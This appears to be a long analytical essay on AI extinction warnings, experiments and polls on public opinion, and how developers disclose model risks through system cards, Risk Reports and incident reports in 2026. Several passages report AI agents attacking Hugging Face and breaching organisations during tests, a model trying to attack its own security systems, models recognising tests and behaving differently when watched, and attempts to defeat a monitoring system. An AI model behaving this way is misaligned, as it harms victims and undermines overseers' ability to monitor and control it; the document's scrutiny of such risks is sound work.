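Some developers' predictions about timing are as hard to check as the theory suggests, but others are easier. In September 2024 Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Three thousand days is about 8 years and nine thousand is about 25, so the prediction will be hard to disprove for a long time. A month later, Amodei said that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or much later, which is even harder to disprove. But in 2011 Shane Legg gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. Although one outcome can't prove a 50% forecast wrong, this one has a date, so anyone can score it along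 with Legg's other forecasts.

Belsunces Gonçalves describes the paper as theoretical, and it does not measure how much of the investment came from vague promises. He also notes that ChatGPT's success made the promises more believable, which is separate from how vague they were. Investors who saw hundreds of uses for a real product had an ordinary reason to invest in the company that made it.

### Replies to the critics

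Many of the warnings are older than the companies. In 1965, Good wrote about the need to control an ultraintelligent machine, and Bristow and colleagues trace concern about controlling AI to problems that researchers described in the mid-twentieth century. Before OpenAI existed, Altman had published his warning about machines wiping people out. So the companies did not invent the fear of superhuman AI to sell chatbots, though they could still be taking advantage of it.

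The second reply is that people with little to gain from the companies' success share the warnings. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who developed several of the techniques behind today's language models, signed the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which would be a strange way to advertise it. Other signatories are as different as Steve Bannon, an ally of Donald Trump, and Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama (Fortune, 2025).

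This is a good answer to the claim that the warnings are a marketing campaign, but AI Now makes a different argument. It says that those who are most vocal about existential risk have done as much to speed up the industry as anyone, and cites an interview with Hinton. It argues that their warnings make flawed systems look all-powerful and encourage the United States to race China. That could be true even if every signatory is sincere, but AI Now doesn't estimate how much investment or political support came from the warnings and how much would have come anyway.

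*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation of the timing, which is that ChatGPT caused both the hype and the fear. It made people want to invest in AI, and the rapid development that followed made more people worry about extinction. This seems right for most of the money that went into AI after 2022, when investors could try the product, but it does not explain the investment in Safe Superintelligence, which had no product.

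A third reply is that companies would not want to attract regulation, which costs money and can delay products. OpenAI's 2023 proposal for an international authority would have let inspectors audit its most powerful systems. Critics answer that some regulation can help a large company. A rule that cost every developer $10 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue from a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 20% from one with $50 million. OpenAI's proposal also exempted weaker systems, which fits the critics' complaint that companies ask for rules on future machines to avoid rules on current ones.

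Regulation can help or hurt the largest companies, depending on the rule. Paperwork requirements mostly hurt small competitors, while a power to stop the biggest training runs would hurt the companies that do them. A company's request for regulation therefore proves neither good faith nor bad. It would be more useful to ask whether the company supports rules that would bind its own products this year.

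Researchers could also test the investment claim more directly than anyone discussed here has, by showing investors the same business plan with and without a promise of AGI and asking how much they would invest. Researchers have already run this kind of test on the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms.

### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made the distraction argument, urging people to stop talking about an AI doomsday because AI "poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The argument depends on the assumption that attention to existential risks reduces attention to present ones.

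Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits, each in five news headlines with short opening texts. The control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

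Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were in the next ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table gives the effect of reading about existential risks, in points on the scale. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold three or four would look significant by chance even if none were true.

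| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–10 | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–10 | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
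| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Six of the seven results for immediate harms also rose, although only one increase was clearly more than chance. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, those ratings should have fallen. Every group considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

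The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2. It was the largest effect in the table, and its corrected p-value was 0.051, just missing the 5% threshold. A critic could fairly call it evidence of distraction, but the larger Study 3 did not replicate it. Its figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which allows for a small fall at most. The two studies also differed in design. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, and each person rated one statement of each kind, while those in Study 3 rated all the statements.

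On balance, the experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make individuals care much less about present harms in the minutes after reading. They are much weaker evidence about institutions. A participant can rate both dangers 10 out of 10, but parliaments have limited time and foundations have limited money, so whatever they devote to extinction is unavailable for problems such as biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against distraction in individuals, but considers the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question.

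Other evidence suggests that talk of extinction has little effect on public opinion. The Center for the Governance of AI (2019) surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 and, as an experiment, had some of them read a message about AI's threat to humanity. The message did not change their policy preferences. This was long before ChatGPT, so the same message might have more effect now.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure for regulation. They blame this partly on people's reluctance to think about death and partly on the difficulty of imagining exponential growth. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health. As campaigners, they have a reason to look for messages that work, but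 they may also be inclined to see success in the ones they prefer. If they are right, extinction would be a poor choice of subject for a company that wanted to distract the public.

### What happens when only the label changes

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, changed only the name of the system, whereas Hoes and Gilardi changed the whole content of the stories people read. Langer and colleagues had noticed that researchers who study attitudes to automated decisions use many different names for the systems, and suspected that this affected the results.

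In their first study, 397 people, mostly in the United Kingdom, each saw one of ten terms, including "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "computer program", "robot" and "sophisticated statistical model". Participants rated how complex, familiar, controllable and human-like they thought the system described by the term was, among other qualities. They also compared it with a person at thirteen tasks, such as predicting the weather, diagnosing mental illness and judging job interviews.

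The second study put six of the terms into short stories, which 622 people read. In one story, an "algorithm" or an "automated system" evaluates a call-centre worker named Chris by analysing recordings of his calls. In another, it tells him which factory machine to check. Some participants read about a human manager instead. All participants used seven-point scales to rate how fair the decision was and how much they trusted it.

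In both studies, the label affected what people thought the system was like, including how complex they believed it to be, and evaluations such as trust. Langer and colleagues conclude that someone could choose a term strategically to influence how people see a system. This supports the general idea that developers' vocabulary can affect opinion.

However, the effect is probably weaker in ordinary life. Participants in the first study knew only the system's name, while a person who uses a chatbot every day has much better information. Langer and colleagues also excluded the few people who could not remember which term they had seen, and newspaper readers who don't notice a word can't be influenced by it in the same way. Participants with more general interest in technology found the systems more familiar and less complex, whatever the name.

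The ten terms did not include "AGI" or "superintelligence", and the questions were about bosses and diagnoses, not laws. No published experiment seems to vary "AI", "AGI" and "superintelligence" in an otherwise identical question about regulation. The survey *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks people to rate from 1 to 7 how far they agree that "AI requires regulation", and its opening questions about attitudes use only the term "AI".

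A pollster could easily run the missing experiment by putting the question to 3,000 people and randomly giving each third a different word. The words would appear without definitions, as in a headline. With 1,000 people per version, a gap of more than about four percentage points between two versions would be unlikely to be due to chance. It would be worth repeating the experiment with definitions to help show whether people react to "superintelligence" as a frightening word or to the idea of a machine that outperforms everyone.

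### Polls on superhuman AI

Polls can't replace that experiment, because if everyone gets the same wording, there is no way to tell whether a different wording would have changed their answers.

The Future of Life Institute published the best-known poll on superintelligence a few days before the 2025 Statement, which it was also behind. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October. Participants first read short descriptions of "expert-level AI" and "superhuman AI", which are close to AGI and superintelligence. Most (64%) thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. A larger majority, 73%, favoured slow, heavily regulated development.

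For expert-level AI, 57% wanted developers to wait for proof of safety or never to build it, 7 points fewer than for superhuman AI. This is the poll's closest comparison of AGI and superintelligence. But participants had read definitions of both terms, so they were comparing two kinds of system, and the gap is little evidence of how the words alone affect opinion.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, made the poll results sound simpler than they were when it announced the statement. It wrote that 64% thought "superintelligence" should wait for scientific agreement on safety. It left out that the 64% included people who never wanted it, and it replaced the poll's term, "superhuman AI". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He apparently got this by subtracting from 100% the 5% who wanted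 to go as fast as possible. His figure therefore combined the 64% who wanted to wait or stop with the 31% who gave some other answer or had no opinion.

The poll is still useful because, even if the institute's wording pushed some people towards caution, it would have to be extremely slanted to reduce support for a race to 5% if most of the public wanted one. A fuller analysis by the Future of Life Institute (2025) also found that majorities accepted the benefits as good reasons to develop such systems and the risks as good reasons not to. People who knew more about AI were even more likely to take the risks seriously.

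The institute believed this was the first large public survey of American attitudes to systems of this kind. But the Center for the Governance of AI had asked about "high-level machine intelligence" in its 2018 survey, defining it as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. That is a reasonable definition of AGI. Among respondents, 31% supported developing such machines and 27% opposed it.

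The two surveys offered different answers, so opposition to AGI can appear to have risen or fallen depending on which answers are compared. In 2018, 27% opposed AGI. In 2025, 57% wanted expert-level AI delayed or banned, while 17% thought that nobody should ever develop it. Someone who wants AGI, but only once it is safe, could have answered "support" in 2018 and still been part of the 57% in 2025. Opinion has probably changed since ChatGPT came out, but these figures can't show by how much.

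Smaller changes in wording can also affect people's answers. When the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute asked Americans whether they would rather slow down or speed up AI development, 72% chose slowing down and 8% chose speeding up. With a more detailed version of the question, 72% still chose slowing down, but 15% chose speeding up.

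## What developers publish about the risks of their systems

Most public information about the dangers of AI models already in use comes from the companies that make them. A developer chooses most of the tests, usually runs them itself, interprets the results and writes the public account of them.

### From a test to a public page

Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic tested how well the model could plan and run a covert influence campaign. The company used a version without safeguards so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. The score fell in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. However, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 and its sister model Fable 5.1 classified the result as inconclusive. The test seemed to be saturated, meaning it was so easy that its scores no longer distinguished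 between models, and the model was trying to influence only simulated people.

Those are fair reasons not to declare that the model had crossed the threshold, but they aren't evidence that it hadn't. People outside Anthropic know that its judgment is debatable only because the company published the score and its reasons, not just the conclusion that the model fell short.

Other findings go through the same steps, and information can be lost at each one. The developer's own staff do most of the testing. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Mythos 5.1 in-house, though outside testers also contributed to its judgment of the risks and its decision to launch. If nobody tests for a danger, there is no finding to publish. A developer also saves many snapshots of a model during training, and a test of an early one may miss an ability the final one has.

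The developer then has to decide whether the results mean that the model has reached a capability threshold. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes how this worked at Anthropic in February 2026. One internal team assessed the model, a second team criticised the assessment, and the work then went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, but the chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can accept or reject. In both companies, the people who make the final decision also have commercial reasons to launch. If three specialists think a model has crossed a threshold and five think it hasn't, the public may see only the conclusion.

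This judgment has become harder because the tests are now too easy for the newest models. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached the next level of ability in AI research, so the company relied on a survey of its own employees. In *Claude Opus 5*, written when that model came out in July, he complained that the tests of autonomy were "fully saturated" and that he saw no sign of Anthropic fixing this.

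The wording of a risk report can overstate the evidence. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, and three days later it corrected several passages. One correction made clear that Anthropic had tried to defeat only one key component of the system that monitors the model, not the whole system. This difference matters a lot to anyone relying on the monitoring. Anthropic listed the changes at the front of the document.

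Anthropic removes some material from its Risk Reports before publishing them, often for good reasons, since details of a biology test could help someone make a weapon. But readers can't tell whether the missing text is dangerous or merely embarrassing. Letting an outsider see more than the public does partly solves this problem. When METR (2026) reviewed one section of the February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic gave METR non-public materials.

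The developer also controls the timing. A system card normally appears on launch day, too late for outside readers to influence the decision to launch. METR's May 2026 review covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but Anthropic had published its risk update on the more capable Mythos Preview a month earlier.

### Frameworks, cards and Risk Reports

Safety frameworks set the thresholds for these judgments. All five developers in the table have a framework, but some frameworks commit the company to more than others.

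| Developer | Safety framework | How it marks dangerous ability | Documents on particular models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | High and Critical levels | System cards, and separate posts about major risks |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 | A separate threshold for each type of danger | System cards, and Risk Reports that cover several models |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | "Critical capability levels" | Model cards, and reports on tests under the framework |
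| Meta | Frontier AI Framework (2025) | High and critical levels of risk | Model cards for its Llama models |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (2025) | Some numerical targets | Model cards |

Meta's 2025 framework stated that the company would stop developing a model that reached the critical level until it could reduce the risk. xAI's framework was unusual in setting numerical targets. One was for a model to lie in fewer than half of the cases on a particular honesty test. Outsiders can check a target like this much more easily than a phrase such as "meaningful help", but this one would still allow a model to lie in almost half of the cases.

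Anthropic has made its Responsible Scaling Policy more flexible. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. In exchange for dropping the pledge, Anthropic promised to publish more of its reasoning, mainly in Risk Reports.

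System cards vary widely in length and detail. The card for Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, though length doesn't guarantee candor. Mowshowitz wrote in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI's card for that model seemed "stingy" after he had read two of Anthropic's. Google has published still less about some tests. Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro named tests without giving the results, which left readers nothing to check.

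Risk Reports, which argue for an overall judgment, can also cover models that are never released to the public. The August 2026 report covers an internal model, called only "Model 2", that seems to be more powerful than Mythos. Anthropic doesn't plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). An unreleased model can still cause harm inside the company, for example by sabotaging research, so the assessment would be incomplete without it.

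In the section on misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August builds its case from eight numbered claims. They include:

- Models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
- The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about will probably do little harm.
- Severe misalignment that runs through all of a model's behaviour and that nobody has noticed is very unlikely.
- If a model does try to do something catastrophic, safeguards will probably limit the damage.
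- Anthropic has thought of enough of the ways in which things could go wrong.

Anthropic then lists reasons the argument could fail. For instance, the models might be better at hiding their abilities than Anthropic believes, or might recognise tests more often. This structure is the best feature of the Risk Reports. A critic can name the claim she rejects, which makes the argument much easier to dispute than two hundred pages of test results and a one-line verdict.

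METR used this advantage in its review of the February report. Anthropic had argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. This criticism of the argument doesn't imply that the risk was high. METR later updated its review because Anthropic had changed the report.

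The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) highlights an unflattering disclosure in the August report, an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen what people do with Anthropic's models. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and it retrospectively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he had been sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed several alarming things that it did not have to. He adds the condition that the company isn't leaving out the worst.

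Between the February and August reports, Anthropic also changed its thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel weapons. A threshold may need to change as people learn more about a danger, but a developer could also change one to avoid crossing it. A reader who compares the ratings in two reports therefore has to check that they refer to the same threshold.

### The Claude Opus 5.5 system card

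Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model makes three main claims about catastrophic risk.

| Claim | Main evidence | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| It can help make known chemical and biological weapons but not novel ones | It differs only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and has several of the same weaknesses | Whether the public version refuses dangerous requests, but not what the model can do without safeguards |
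| It is far from replacing Anthropic's researchers | Internal measures of the pace of development, and outside testing | How it does on public research tasks, but not the internal measures |
| The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low | The argument in the August Risk Report | The reasoning, and any incidents that become public, but not Anthropic's monitoring records |

Anthropic calls its two weapons thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. To reach CB-2, it would have to stand in for the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

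Anthropic's argument that Opus 5.5 falls short of CB-2 depends heavily on its judgment of an earlier model, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had decided that Mythos 5.1 fell short because of certain weaknesses, and Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of them. To judge this argument, a reader needs the Mythos 5.1 card, where Anthropic describes the tests and says it holds its judgment "with some uncertainty". The equivalent paragraph about Opus 5.5 omits that phrase. Each step from one model to the next may be small and reasonable, but if Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5.1, it is probably wrong about Opus 5.5 as well.

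Outsiders can't easily repeat the biology tests because the public version blocks many of the requests they involve. Biology organisations can apply for unrestricted access through a verification programme, according to Exame's *Anthropic lança Claude Opus 5.5, com desempenho do Fable 5.1* (2026), so some qualified laboratories could test part of the claim.

On AI research, Anthropic reports that it has not seen a sustained doubling in the pace of development that it can attribute to AI. A doubling would mean making a year's progress in six months. Deciding how much of a speedup to attribute to AI takes a lot of judgment. Suppose Anthropic's progress became 2.4 times as fast in a year when it also hired many engineers and bought far more chips. If the extra staff and chips explain a factor of 1.5, AI accounts for a factor of 1.6, which is less than a doubling. If they explain a factor of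 only 1.2, AI accounts for a factor of 2, and the company has reached a doubling. An outsider would need Anthropic's internal records to tell which estimate is right.

METR (2026) provided a limited outside check. It had access to Opus 5.5 for 10 business days, under an unpaid agreement, and used five tasks, including a version of a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR was trying to assess whether AI had already dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research, and whether Opus 5.5 would do so now. It did not set out to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold, or to assess the model's alignment. METR drafted the summary in the card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Anthropic describes the findings of external testing as consistent with its own. This is useful support, though 10 business days is not long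 to examine a model meant for projects that take people weeks.

Two months earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, had put alignment risk at "very low". Anthropic had already given Claude Fable 5 that rating, and it reasoned that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no worrying new tendencies. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). In the August Risk Report, Anthropic raised the company-wide rating to "low", and the rating was unchanged when Opus 5.5 came out.

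Anthropic attributes the higher rating to greater uncertainty after the incidents, which showed that its models could do something serious in the real world that its assessment had not accounted for. The change does not reflect worse behaviour by Opus 5.5, which did better than its predecessors in behavioural tests. Across nearly 2,000 simulated scenarios, it tried to get round its limits about 85% less often than Opus 5 did, Exame reports. It is less clear how much the rating rose, because the summaries of the cards don't put numbers on "low" or "very low".

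Anthropic acknowledges signs that Opus 5.5 often suspects it is being tested, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that behaves well when it thinks it is being watched could score well on safety tests and still be unsafe. Anthropic writes in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that its alignment testing has become broader but "still has limits".

The card also includes bad results, which a document written purely as marketing would have left out. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as a coding and computer-use agent, without the extra safeguards it adds for customers, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model it tested. Opus 5.5 also did worse than Opus 5 in long conversations about tracking and surveillance.

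### OpenAI's declaration about Astra

Anthropic argued that Opus 5.5 had not reached the company's most serious thresholds, whereas OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached one of its own. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, a conclusion it had come to the night before. On 1 September, two days before OpenAI began releasing the model, *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that Astra met the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so.

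A model reaches this threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without a person's help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's evidence included Astra's perfect score on a public benchmark. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers during training, so it also built a private test from 20 more recent flaws. In expert-led assessments, Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system.

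The evidence shows that Astra is dangerous in the wrong hands, but readers can't tell from the post whether it strictly meets the first condition. A browser and an operating system are two kinds of target, and the condition requires "many". This uncertainty matters less than if OpenAI had declared the model safe, because wrongly reporting that a model has reached a threshold mostly leads to unnecessary safeguards.

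Proving that a model can do something is also easier than proving that it can't. One new, working exploit from Astra is enough to show that it can make them. To show that Opus 5.5 can't help design a new weapon, Anthropic has to argue that its tests would have revealed the ability if the model had it. Once OpenAI had declared the threshold reached, it had the harder task of proving that its safeguards were good enough.

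OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra does not refuse every such request, OpenAI adds separate software to catch those it misses. Another test, modelled on the Hugging Face attack, measured whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of working on its task. Sol tried to in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

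OpenAI also wrote that its ordinary safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but it gave no results to support this, so outsiders can't check the claim from the post. They can't repeat the private tests either. The post covers less than the Opus 5.5 card, since it leaves out biology and AI research. OpenAI promised to publish more detail on its safety testing in Astra's system card at launch.

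*Path to Astra* is strongest on what OpenAI did in response to its test results. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, held back larger training runs for longer and restricted access to the model's advanced cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that OpenAI said the safeguards might interrupt work unrelated to cybersecurity. When a developer gives up revenue and time because of a test result, outsiders have a reason to think it takes the result seriously.

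### How incidents became public in 2026

Developers publish system cards and Risk Reports when they have finished them, but incidents can happen at any time, and the public sometimes hears about them first from the victim. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI cited the attack as a reason to strengthen its monitoring and containment during training.

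The fullest accounts came out on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. OpenAI published its technical report that day, and METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, published reports of their own. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack and that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their test was scored. An outside investigation like this depends on the developer for records, but it is more credible than a company's account of its own failure.

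OpenAI handled the disclosure of a breach of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, less well. It learned of the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. A company needs some time to establish what happened, and publishing too early can help other attackers, but neither reason justifies a long delay in telling the affected government privately.

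OpenAI published *Path to Astra* during that delay. The post discusses the Hugging Face attack but not the Medicare breach, even though one of its aims was to be transparent about the remaining risks. It covers a single model, which may have had nothing to do with the breach, but people who read it on 1 September still had an incomplete picture of OpenAI's recent record. OpenAI can disclose problems quickly when it wants to. In August, it took less than a day to announce a worrying test result that nobody outside the company knew about.

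Anthropic's disclosure in July was also late, since the earliest tests involved were from April. The August Risk Report then connected the failures to the company's overall rating, which news stories and incident reports rarely do. Readers could see how far the failures had reduced Anthropic's confidence.

### Outside gradings

Two groups compare how much developers disclose. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, a panel of experts grades companies on their safety practices, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), from the same month, gives a company one point for each item it discloses from a list of 100, including facts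 about its training data, computing power and users.

| Developer | AI Safety Index | Transparency Index, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 46 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 35 |
| Google DeepMind (Google in the Transparency Index) | C | 41 |
| Meta | D | 31 |
| xAI | D | 14 |

The Transparency Index and the Safety Index both put Anthropic first among these five companies and xAI last or close to it, but they measure different things. IBM, which doesn't build frontier models, scored 95 on the Transparency Index, more than twice Anthropic's score. A company can get many points on that index for describing its training data without explaining how it would stop a dangerous model from escaping. The Safety Index addresses that question more directly, but its grades depend more on expert judgment, and a campaign group runs it. No company got higher than a D on the Safety Index for its plans to prevent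 existential risk.

The average score on the Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Some of the fall may come from changes to the indicators and the list of companies, so it doesn't prove that every company became more secretive. The scores predate Anthropic's Risk Reports and all the incidents of summer 2026.

### How little the documents cover superintelligence

OpenAI describes itself as a superintelligence research company, but the words "AGI" and "superintelligence" don't appear in *Path to Astra*. The closest it comes is a sentence near the end: "The models that follow Astra will demand more of us." The contents list of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 card has well over a hundred headings, and "AGI" appears in only one, as part of the name of the ARC-AGI test. The misalignment section of the August Risk Report is at least sixty pages long, and its "Looking forward" part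 is about one page.

It makes sense for a system card to cover only abilities that testers can measure. The card is supposed to help people decide whether a particular model is safe to release, and testers can't examine a model that doesn't exist. Speculation about superintelligence would not help a hospital or a bank understand Opus 5.5. Keeping to measurable abilities also avoids the arguments over definitions that make "AGI" hard to use in a contract.

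Readers can learn how often Astra refuses to help a hacker, but not how likely OpenAI thinks it is that its main project will end in disaster. This doesn't settle whether developers should publish such estimates, and the law may require them to disclose other information.

The thresholds for AI research come closest to filling the gap. If AI doubled the pace of Anthropic's work and kept it there, the company might be near the start of the recursive self-improvement that many people expect to lead to superintelligence. Anthropic reports on that possibility with each major model, but describes it in terms of productivity. Someone who doesn't know the argument about self-improvement could think the paragraph on "2× acceleration" was about how efficient the company's engineers are.

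## Whether developers should publish candid risk assessments

In a candid risk assessment, a developer would tell the public how dangerous it thinks its whole project is, not only how its latest model did on tests. No major developer seems to have published one, although executives and researchers have revealed some of their views in essays, interviews and social media posts.

### What a candid assessment would contain

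A candid assessment would include four things that system cards generally leave out:

- The developer's own probability of catastrophe. The number needs an outcome and a date, since a 10% chance of human extinction by 2036 is a far worse forecast than a 10% chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack.
- Its reasons for building the technology anyway.
- What it would do if its safeguards failed, including which findings would make it stop training and who would decide.
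- How far its staff disagree with the official view.

A single official risk estimate can hide a lot of disagreement. Suppose a company asks 200 of its researchers for the chance that AI kills most people within ten years, and 120 say 2% while 80 say 25%. The median is 2% and the average is about 11%, but neither figure shows that 80 of the researchers put the chance at one in four.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives three reasons for continuing to build AI. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. If Anthropic concluded that it couldn't, he writes, "we would stop". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely or how Anthropic would find out that he was wrong.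 The promise would be more useful if it named a test result or a kind of incident that would make the company stop, because outsiders could then see whether Anthropic kept it.

### What executives and researchers have said

Some of the bluntest statements are also the oldest. In February 2015, Altman warned in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity. He added that an engineered virus was more certain to come but unlikely to kill every human. That June he told a conference that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", but there would be great companies in the meantime. This sounds like a joke, but Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, also quotes him as saying that, if he were President Obama, he might commit $100 billion to AI safety.

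Altman was still talking this way after ChatGPT came out. In January 2023, Bove (2023) reported Altman's view that if AI went badly it would be "lights-out for all of us". On 30 May, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. *Sam Altman and other technologists warn* (Bove, 2023) reported that the statement compared the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not include an estimate of how likely extinction was.

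A few people at the companies have given numbers.

| Date | Who | Outcome | Probability | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Dario Amodei | Something goes catastrophically wrong for human civilisation | 10–25% | None given |
| March 2024 | Elon Musk, xAI | AI ends humanity | 10–20% | None given |
| September 2025 | Dario Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | None given |
| September 2026 | Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | More than 10% | Ten years |

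These figures are all personal estimates, and they are hard to compare because the outcomes differ and only Hubinger's has a deadline. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. According to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, he also wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

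Hubinger's estimate is consistent with Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment, which was "low" that month, because the rating is about Anthropic's existing systems. Hubinger agrees that the risk from those is low. He worries about superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement, as he explained in a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*. Someone who read only the rating would not learn that the person in charge of alignment science expects far greater danger within ten years.

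### What executives tell legislators

When Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity and suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs. Altman replied by talking about jobs. Gary Marcus, testifying beside him, pointed out that Altman had not said what his worst fear was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways (quoted in Leach, 2026, *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*). He did not mention extinction in this answer, but two weeks later he signed the statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

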